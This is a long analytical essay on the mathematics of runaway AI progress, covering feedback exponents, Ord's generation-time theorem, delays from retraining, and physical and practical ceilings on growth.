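dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

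With a fixed number of human researchers, A appears only as A^(1 − β), so the feedback exponent is below 1 and progress is slower than exponential. In Jones's original account, exponential progress depended on the number of people also growing exponentially.

AI could change this because better software supplies more research labour. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, the amount of research they do with a given amount of computing power. The total labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

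dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k, and the feedback exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI labour force, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but the next ideas are harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, p is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent with each doubling. Swapping the two values makes p 0.8, and the growth rate then falls by about 13 per cent with each doubling.

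The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It exceeds 1 exactly when p does. We can estimate it from past growth because, if human research labour grows at a steady rate, technology in Jones's equation settles at a growth rate λ/β times as high. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains the usual inference that if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, full automation should make that growth explosive.

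This derivation assumes only that AI systems can do all the research and that better software lets a fixed stock of computers run more of them. It doesn't require faster chips or more intelligent machines. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He notes that no one has yet used this approach to model an explosion of intelligence itself.

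In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, Solomonoff suggested that the crowding term could even favour the machines. Two scientists working separately do about twice as much as one, and far more if they communicate well. The parts of a single large machine could share all their information in full detail, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. That would put λ above 1, outside the range that Jones allowed.

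Trammell thinks the usual models understate crowding among researchers. The models include the number of researchers, L, as L^λ, so doubling it always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. If he is right, progress also depends on how fast people or machines get better at dividing research into parts that can proceed at the same time.

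In Trammell's model, the runaway is unaffected if these methods improve at least as fast as research labour grows. If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology improves, the runaway still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb for ever. A value of λ measured on human research teams therefore does not show what would happen with a vastly larger workforce.

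Feedback between technologies could also produce a runaway, even where p for a single technology is below 1. Suppose software improves at a rate of kX^0.8 Y^0.4, where X is the quality of software and Y the quality of chips, and chips improve at a rate of kY^0.8 X^0.4. Neither technology would run away if the other stayed constant. But if X and Y start equal, they stay equal, and each grows with an exponent of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is above 1.

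*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models loops of this type between fields of research, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result weakens any argument based on software alone in which p is slightly below 1, though the date depends heavily on the values the modellers chose.

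### Moravec, Kurzweil and growth just short of a singularity

All of these models assume a power law, mainly because it is simple. Between 1999 and 2003 Moravec tried other equations, and Kurzweil used one of them to argue that growth could be super-exponential without reaching infinity.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to world knowledge W multiplies computing power V, so that V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate, W rises linearly and V exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V². This is the power law with p = 2, so V reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions, giving dW/dt = 1 + V. Progress then looks like Moore's law for a long time, while people produce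 most of the new knowledge, but still ends in a singularity.

He considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root. It also remained with V = W², which would hold if knowledge raised both the power of each computer and the number of computers in proportion. A singularity therefore does not require knowledge to have an exponential effect on computing power. With V = W, however, the singularity disappeared and growth was only exponential.

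Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge in 2003. Sandberg quotes him as saying that a rate of increase equal to knowledge raised to a power above 1 was difficult to justify in theory. He preferred growth proportional to A log A. He gave the example of a computer network with n users, where he thought the value to each user grows as log n, so the total value grows as n log n.

The substitution u = ln A turns dA/dt = kA ln A into du/dt = ku, so u grows exponentially and A = A0^(e^(kt)), where the starting value A0 is above 1. This double exponential is finite at every date.

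Kurzweil's example gives the equation only limited support, because the value of a network is not the rate at which its users make discoveries. Ord gives an example that fits better. In it, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work. He adds that crowding or harder ideas could easily make growth slower than this.

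An earlier Kurzweil model also produced a double exponential, by assuming that the resources for computing grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asked why they would not grow with knowledge instead, since knowledge makes the economy richer. Adding this feedback, by making resources proportional to knowledge, would make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to the square of its current amount, so it would reach infinity in a finite time.

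Growth without a singularity is not necessarily slower than growth with one. Moravec's version of the equation, dA/dt = kA(1 + ln A), produces double-exponential growth. Starting from A = 1 with k = 0.25, it gives 5.6 after 4 years and about 10^64 after 20 years, when the power law with p = 1.1 has reached only 1,024. One second before its singularity in year 40, the power law stands at about 10^91, while the double exponential has more than 9,500 digits. The power law overtakes it only in a final instant too short to matter. Kurzweil's equation therefore offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the speed of progress.

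### The condition for reaching infinity

Ord states a condition that covers all these cases. Let growth follow dA/dt = f(A), where f is positive at every level from A0 upwards. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity.

A finite-time singularity occurs if this integral converges, meaning its total stays below some finite limit however high A goes. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^p with p above 1, the integral gives the same date as the solution above.

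The equations differ in how long each doubling of A takes. When f(A) = kA, every doubling takes the same time, so the total time has no limit. When f(A) = kA ln A, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. These times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … still grows past any number. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm, which gives f(A) = kA(ln A)², restored the singularity. The times then shrink roughly as 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 1.65, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

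He then looked for the exact boundary and kept finding new cases. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) speeds growth up to a triple exponential, which still has no singularity, but raising ln(ln A) to any power above 1 produces one. The same pattern repeats with each further logarithm, without end. Growth can therefore come extremely close to a singularity without having one, and no measurement could distinguish the cases on either side of the boundary.

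### Why a finite record cannot confirm a singularity

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A, up to infinity. Suppose researchers have measured f perfectly while A rose from 1 to 1,000. The integral over that range is the time the rise took, which is always finite. Whether the whole integral converges depends on f above 1,000, where there are no measurements.

Suppose, for example, that f(A) is 0.25A² up to A = 1,000 and 250A above it. For just under four years, A follows the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), and anyone who extended the curve at that point would expect a singularity within two days. But A then grows exponentially, doubling about once a day forever, so there is no singularity.

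It would also be a mistake to rule out a singularity because growth has been exponential so far. Starting from A = 1, if f(A) is 0.25A until A reaches 1,000, growth is exactly exponential for 27.6 years. If the exponent on A then rises to 1.1, with no jump in the growth rate, a singularity follows 40 years later.

Jafari and colleagues propose plotting the logarithm of dA/dt against the logarithm of A, using observed data, and taking the slope as an estimate of p. For a pure power law, the slope is p at every point. But the equation dA/dt = A(1 + ln A) has no singularity, and its slope is also always above 1, falling from 2 at the start to 1.1 when A is about 8,100. A slope above 1 shows that the percentage growth rate is rising with A. Forecasting infinity requires the further assumption that the slope will stay above 1 by some fixed margin.

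The test also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Jafari and colleagues treat two capability scales as equivalent if one is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, but shifting it changes the slope. If a system scores 10 points and the slope there is 0.9, adding 10 points to every score raises the slope to 1.8, although the system has not changed. Computational efficiency avoids this problem because it has a natural zero, but many test scores have no natural zero.

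A rising growth rate does not by itself show that growth will reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This is super-exponential but slower than Kurzweil's double exponential, and it has no singularity, although many readers of the economic models would take those monthly figures for hyperbolic growth.

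Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a runaway, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. This is reasonable, because a power law that has held over a wide range may well hold a little further. But the evidence weakens the further a forecaster extends the power law, and a singularity requires extending it without limit. Ord would also look at how the exponent is changing and how short each pass round the feedback loop can become.

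Forecasting how long A takes to grow a thousandfold requires knowing f only over that range. With k = 0.25 and A0 = 1, the rise takes about 4 years if p is 2, 20 years if p is 1.1, 28 years if p is 1 and 40 years if p is 0.9. These differences are large enough to matter for planning, and none of the times depends on whether A would eventually reach infinity.

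## Can a loop made of separate steps still run away?

A feedback loop made of separate steps can still reach infinity by a fixed date, but only if the steps shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord proved this in August 2026. He argued that the usual equations make runaway growth look too easy because they leave out how long each pass around the loop takes.

### Why finitely many steps are not enough

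In an equation such as dA/dt = kA^p, any rise in ability A immediately speeds up research. Real developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume climbs in steps. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well, but a pass round an AI feedback loop can take months or years.

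Suppose that each pass takes exactly one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches a singularity after one year. In the stepwise version, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many passes fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of larger finite gains, such as adding e^A at each pass, which takes A past 10^19 after three passes.

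### Ord's theorem

Ord then let the length of the passes vary. He calls the time one pass takes the *generation time*, as in the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the nth pass takes a time T_n and adds ΔA_n to A, there is a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to more than any finite number.

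Ord names the condition on time after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the condition on gains the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many passes finish before any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, infinitely many passes leave A below some limit, as in Chalmers's series that stops at 21 per cent. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many passes finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite value before that date.

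Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth pass takes it to a number with 620 digits, all in 25 months. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth pass takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is about 100.6 years and the total gain has no limit, so there is a singularity.

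A process can grow slowly even if it has a singularity. One second before the second process in this pair reaches infinity, it has raised A by only about 2,190.

### Why shrinking doubling times can mislead

Forecasters usually track how long AI takes to double on some measure. This doubling time depends on both how long each pass through the loop takes and how much AI improves in it, so ever-larger gains can push it towards zero even if the passes never get shorter.

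This happens in the example where each pass takes a year and adds A². Dividing each year by the number of doublings in it gives doubling times of 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. The later doubling times roughly halve each year, much like those of the hyperbola 4/(4 − t). But the hyperbola has only one doubling of each length, whereas the fifth year here contains almost eleven doublings of 1.1 months. The doublings in each pass still add up to a full year, however short they become.

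Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of accelerating growth, but not of an approaching singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Does the delay matter, or the steps?

Two models in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper that cites Ord, help to answer the objection that a staircase may be a poor picture of research, since researchers make small improvements all the time.

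In their main model, ideas arrive one at a time at random moments, and each multiplies the quality of AI software. Better software shortens the average wait for the next idea. Progress comes entirely in steps, yet a singularity is certain if the returns to research, r, are above 1 and impossible otherwise, as in the continuous equation. With the paper's illustrative values, and ideas that each double quality, the first wait averages 4.5 months and each later wait averages about 0.76 times the one before. The total of all the waits averages 19 months. This agrees with Ord's theorem, because nothing in the model stops the waits from shrinking towards zero.

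Their other model lets quality rise smoothly, but each improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. If the delay is three months, the workforce for the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so researchers can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period, so the model has no singularity for any value of r.

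A minimum delay therefore rules out the singularity, whether or not progress comes in steps. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, A would grow from a thousand to a million in 6.4 months, and from a million to a trillion in the next 6.4 months.

Li and colleagues limit the result to models in which all the feedback passes through the delay. Their proof does not cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback. Nothing in AI development is instantaneous, though some changes to the software around a model come close.

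### The doubling series with a floor

Adding a minimum generation time to the four-year doubling series is the simplest way to see its effect. In that series, AI researchers double their computers' speed in 24 months, then in 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. Each generation doubles the speed once, so generation time and doubling time are the same.

If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because somebody has to make and install the new chips, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months and raise speed 32-fold. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. From then on, speed multiplies by 4,096 a year without reaching a singularity, and after 59.5 months it is more than 260,000 times its original level.

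The length of the floor matters enormously:

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to reach the floor | Speed by then | Yearly growth afterwards | Speed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 46.5 months | 32 times | 4,096-fold | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 45 months | 16 times | 16-fold | 512 times |
| 6 months | 42 months | 8 times | 4-fold | 64 times |
| 12 months | 36 months | 4 times | 2-fold | 16 times |

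Without any feedback, doubling every two years would give about 5.7 times the original speed after five years. A one-year floor keeps the speed within a factor of three of that trend, while a one-month floor puts it tens of thousands of times above. None of the rows reaches infinite speed in finite time.

### How long do real loops take?

Ord estimates that real feedback loops take from seconds to decades. The longest involve changing hardware. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips, could take decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also puts the longest lags in chip production, where companies have to build new factories. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Loops that take seconds change the software around a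 model, such as the tools it can use.

A very short loop is not enough for a runaway if it soon runs out of improvements. An AI agent could repeatedly redesign the software around its model, but Ord thinks the agent is very unlikely to keep improving for long while the model stays the same. The generation times that matter most are those of loops that can keep producing gains.

Some forecasts of rapid acceleration would require large jumps or shortcuts because training currently takes too long. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading models can take three months or more to train. They also calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. Li and colleagues say this calculation uses the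 same series of doubling times as their own example. In that series, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, which is less than a current training run, and the ninth would take about 16 days.

This is not a contradiction, because one training run can produce more than one doubling, and developers could also improve a model without retraining it. But the forecast holds only if at least one of these happens or training runs become much shorter. Chan and colleagues acknowledge they "lack direct evidence" on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

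### Does retraining from scratch block the acceleration?

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect of training time is Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

In his first argument, he divides development into two stages, improving the software and retraining the model. Ignoring retraining, he estimated that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the figure could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. One extra doubling of efficiency lets them do this, if they use it to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a more capable one in the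 same time. The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five, which makes the acceleration about 20 per cent slower.

Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were otherwise enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The argument also assumes that developers can spread each training run over enough chips at once. Davidson warned that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they cannot.

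His second argument, a simple simulation, gave a larger slowdown. The simulation starts when AI has just taken over all the research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the computing power then goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency reaches infinity in the model.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
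|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The two arguments differ because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while in the simulation automation arrives when training still takes 100 days. Retraining would therefore slow a gradual transition less than a sudden one.

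Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs became much shorter beforehand or developers found large gains that needed no retraining. Eth and Davidson also thought that workarounds could allow a runaway (*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, 2025). Chan and colleagues mention two workarounds, which are to improve the same model repeatedly after its main training and to make training itself more efficient, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

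Ord expects training times to reach a limit that developers cannot reduce, but neither of Davidson's calculations includes such a limit, so neither tests his objection. Still, developers would need a great deal of progress even to approach a very low limit, judging by Davidson's own central figures. Cutting a 100-day run to one day takes between six and seven halvings. If the rest of the cycle speeds up at the same rate, each halving requires six doublings of software efficiency. That makes about 40 doublings in all, or roughly a trillionfold gain. Software may well run out of possible improvements before training runs get that short.

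The two arguments are compatible. Davidson shows how progress could keep accelerating while training runs get shorter, and Ord shows that it cannot reach infinity once the runs stop getting shorter.

### Ord's phases of an explosion

Ord considers a floor on generation time particularly likely, and describes how an explosion might unfold if there is one:

- **Phase 0.** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the familiar rate.
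- **Phase 1.** AI does more and more of the research and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate climbs, so the curve looks super-exponential.
- **Phase 2.** AI does all the research, but the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- **Phase 3.** AI approaches some upper limit on its abilities, and the curve flattens.

In the doubling series with a one-month floor, phase 1 ends after 46.5 months and phase 2 begins. The sequence assumes that each pass improves AI by the same percentage. If each pass added the same amount instead, growth in phase 2 would become linear. If the percentage gains kept growing, as in the example that adds A², growth would be faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time. Ord finds equal percentages quite plausible but has no measurements to support them, so the return to exponential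 growth is much less certain than the absence of a singularity.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, would probably not set off an explosion at all. He still found an explosion credible.

### How much does it matter that growth stays finite?

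The theorem shows that a loop with a minimum generation time cannot reach infinite capability in finite time. Any real loop seems bound to have such a minimum, since even a signal takes time to cross a chip. A forecast that AI will become infinitely capable by a certain date therefore fails, whatever the measured value of r.

Whether people can keep up depends on how short the generation time can become and how much each pass adds. In the example with a one-month floor, a researcher whose mind ran on the computers would, by the end of the fifth year, do a year's thinking in about two minutes. Its overseers would be in the position of Vinge's jailers, since during an hour's meeting it would have about thirty years to prepare its next proposal. With a one-year floor, the researcher would need about three weeks to do a year's thinking, so people would have a much better chance of following its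 work.

Longer steps do not necessarily make change easier to handle. Growth of 4,096-fold a year could come as a doubling every month or an eightfold jump every three months. The quarterly jumps would leave more time between new systems, but each system would differ far more from the one before. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases could deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

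## If nothing real can be infinite, does the singularity fail?

A finite world cannot contain infinite knowledge or computing power, so a forecast that either will literally become infinite is almost certainly false. The intelligence explosion and the human-pace definition do not require infinity, and depend instead on how far progress can go before something stops it.

### The objection from a finite world

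Kurzweil and Moravec, who both helped develop the mathematics of runaway growth, themselves raised the objection that nothing real can be infinite. In the 2003 discussion where he argued for growth proportional to A log A, Kurzweil found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world" (quoted by Ord). Moravec argued that an infinite process cannot occur in a universe with finitely many states.

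A process that keeps producing new results for ever needs unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If fixed rules take it from each state to the next, it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps, and from then on it repeats itself for ever. A machine with three bits starts to repeat within eight steps, and adding memory only postpones the repetition.

Economists have used the objection as a rule for choosing between models. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, held that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, adopted this rule because infinite knowledge would imply infinite income per person. They also required that knowledge shrink towards zero as one looks further back, without being exactly zero at any finite date.

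They then tested dA/dt = kA^p. The equation breaks the rule about the future if p is above 1 and the rule about the past if p is below 1, so only p = 1 passes. For example, with k = 0.25 and a present level of 1, the curve for p = 1.1 becomes infinite 40 years from now, and the curve for p = 0.9 was at zero 40 years ago. Once the model includes a steadily growing population, even p = 1 fails, and a model passes only if p is below 1 and knowledge starts from one exact level.

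The full test therefore rejects nearly every standard growth model, including almost all versions of Jones's account of ordinary technological progress. Hakenes and Irmen concluded that the right equation may be hard to find, and suggested models with discrete time steps as one possibility. Their paper is weak evidence against runaway growth in particular. Economists still find Jones's model useful even though it goes wrong in the past, and a model that goes wrong in the future is in much the same position.

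The computer scientist Ed Felten made a different case in the Princeton CITP blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially. But the equations in which AI labour pushes p above 1 provide a theoretical basis, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

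The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the claim about the human world in a comment under the post. He noted that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether growth could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity. Felten does not answer that question in the post, which covers only the literal meaning and leaves the others to later posts.

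### What physics allows

Physics sets limits on how much energy computation needs, how much information a machine can store, how fast it can work and how quickly it can spread.

The energy limit concerns erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k here is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer drawing one kilowatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information in an erased bit must go either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

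Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that lose no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such reversible operations are enough for any computation, so in principle a computer need not release any heat. In practice computers make errors, and Lloyd points out that correcting them takes energy.

Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg gives a limit of about 10^43 bits for a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre. Such a machine could have up to 2^(10^43) states, a number with about 3 × 10^42 digits. This limit supports Moravec's argument, but it also shows how long a process could run before it had to repeat itself.

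Energy also limits computing speed. Lloyd calculated that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary logical operations a second. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the work among more components does not raise the total, because each component then has less energy and runs more slowly.

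This machine is unlikely ever to be built, because all its matter would have to turn into energy. Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations a second. Gravity may also lower the ultimate limit, to about 10^47 operations a second for a kilogram, according to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*.

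When computers cannot get any better, a civilisation can still build more of them. Hutter calls improving a fixed amount of matter an inward explosion, and converting more and more matter into computers an outward one. The speed of light limits the outward kind because, as Sandberg notes, the volume a civilisation can reach in time t is at most 4πc³t³/3. If resources are spread evenly through space, the amount within reach therefore cannot keep growing exponentially. It can grow by at most about 3 per cent a year after a century of expansion, and by 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.

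In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole universe. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his result as at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years passes 10^120 on its 399th doubling, after about 800 years.

These limits therefore rule out endless exponential growth as firmly as they rule out a finite-time singularity. Yet computer speed grew exponentially for decades, and rejecting Moore's law in 1970 because it could not last for 800 years would not have improved anyone's forecasts.

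### A curve can be accurate until just before it fails

Sandberg replies to Hakenes and Irmen that he sees no reason why a highly simplified model of a complex process should have to hold for all time. He compares growth models with theories of gravity. Newton's formula gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers can still use it to predict the motion of planets. He thinks a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on what it does at the singularity.

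Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes AI's abilities will become infinite. Moravec likewise said that Vinge never meant an actual infinity. The modellers usually claim that growth could follow the curve over a large range, and that the curve would predict it better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential.

The hyperbola 4/(4 − t), for instance, would be accurate until a day and a half before it becomes infinite if growth stopped at 1,000 times the starting level, and until two minutes before if growth stopped at a million times. Ord says that hyperbolic growth will probably stop fitting earlier than exponential growth would, but not necessarily at a lower level.

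A real process would probably slow down before it reached its ceiling. Ord suggests modelling this with a braking term that is tiny at first and dominates near the ceiling. For the hyperbola, one such equation is dA/dt = 0.25A²(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, 1 − A/K is close to 1 and growth is almost hyperbolic. As A approaches K, 1 − A/K approaches 0 and growth slows to a stop.

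The table compares a sudden stop with this gradual brake. "The date" is t = 4, when the original hyperbola has its singularity.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | When the hyperbola hits it | Fastest growth with the brake | When growth is fastest with the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year before the date | 25% a year | 11 months before the date |
| 10 | 5 months before | 62.5% a year | 4 weeks after |
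| 1,000 | 1.5 days before | 6,250% a year | 1 week after |
| 1,000,000 | 2 minutes before | 6,250,000% a year | 25 minutes after |

With a high ceiling, nothing becomes infinite, but growth reaches its greatest speed very close to the calculated date and then gives way to a plateau. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) interpreted singularities this way in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, writing that they do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

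However, the change can begin much earlier than it does in the table. Johansen and Sornette found that the growth rate of the world's population peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their fitted curve became infinite, which left roughly the last 4 per cent of the period they studied. They thought the likely causes were friction and the finite size of the system. The last 4 per cent of the four-year hyperbola is about two months, and at the start of those two months the curve has reached only 25 times its starting level. A model can therefore fit 96 per cent of the record and still greatly overstate how far growth will go.

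### How low could the ceiling be?

The reply that a model can fit over a huge range assumes that such a range exists. If the ceiling is four times the starting level, growth can be unremarkable even with a feedback exponent of 2. With the gradual brake, growth starts at about 19 per cent a year, rises to 25 per cent and then declines. People living through the process might never notice an acceleration, even though the equation without the brake has a singularity.

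Ord lists several places where the ceiling might lie:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfairly balanced game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The best possible mind might need more matter and energy than the solar system contains, and expansion to other stars is slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
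- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make poor use of its hardware.
- **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded.
- **The starting point.** An AI system may have weaknesses that stop the improvement before any of the other limits matter.

Physical limits on computation therefore set only the highest possible ceiling, and the ceiling for a particular type of hardware can be much lower. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. Reliable transistors need far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and charging the wires between them takes still more.

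At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, ordinary progress would use up this room for improvement in about 21 years. If computer speed could rise only as much as efficiency, Yudkowsky's doubling series would stop before its eighth doubling. The total speedup would be far from infinite, but a researcher running 200 times faster would still be very hard to keep up with.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, gives much higher ceilings by allowing for new kinds of chip, better software and more factories. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Its estimates of the room for improvement are:

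| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 10^5 times |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 10^14 times |

Together these gains come to about 10^23 with energy captured on Earth and 10^32 with all the Sun's energy. The chip estimate assumes that each operation erases ten bits, and reversible computing might exceed it.

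The software figure is the least certain. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If the brain's operations are as useful as the model's, people learn about 10^5 times more efficiently. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10. The total is then 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12 on a logarithmic scale. Few of these steps rest on direct measurements, and Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before any physical limit.

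Even so, by Davidson's central figures, shrinking a 100-day training run to one day takes roughly a trillionfold gain, so the upper limit on software and the lower limit on generation time could matter at about the same stage.

Intelligence is different from effective compute and may have a lower ceiling. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn and extra speed cannot improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it takes so long that there is still room to improve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh applied Vinge's point about a dog's mind to chess, saying that a dog will never beat a decent human player, however fast it thinks.

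The real world leaves more room for improvement than chess, but general intelligence also has a maximum on a formal measure that Hutter describes. An agent's score is its average success across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, and always lies between 0 and 1. Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Hutter doubts that they are close to the top but cannot rule it out. He notes that a small lead near the top might still be decisive, as a fraction of a second can be in a race.

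### Measures that can harmlessly reach infinity

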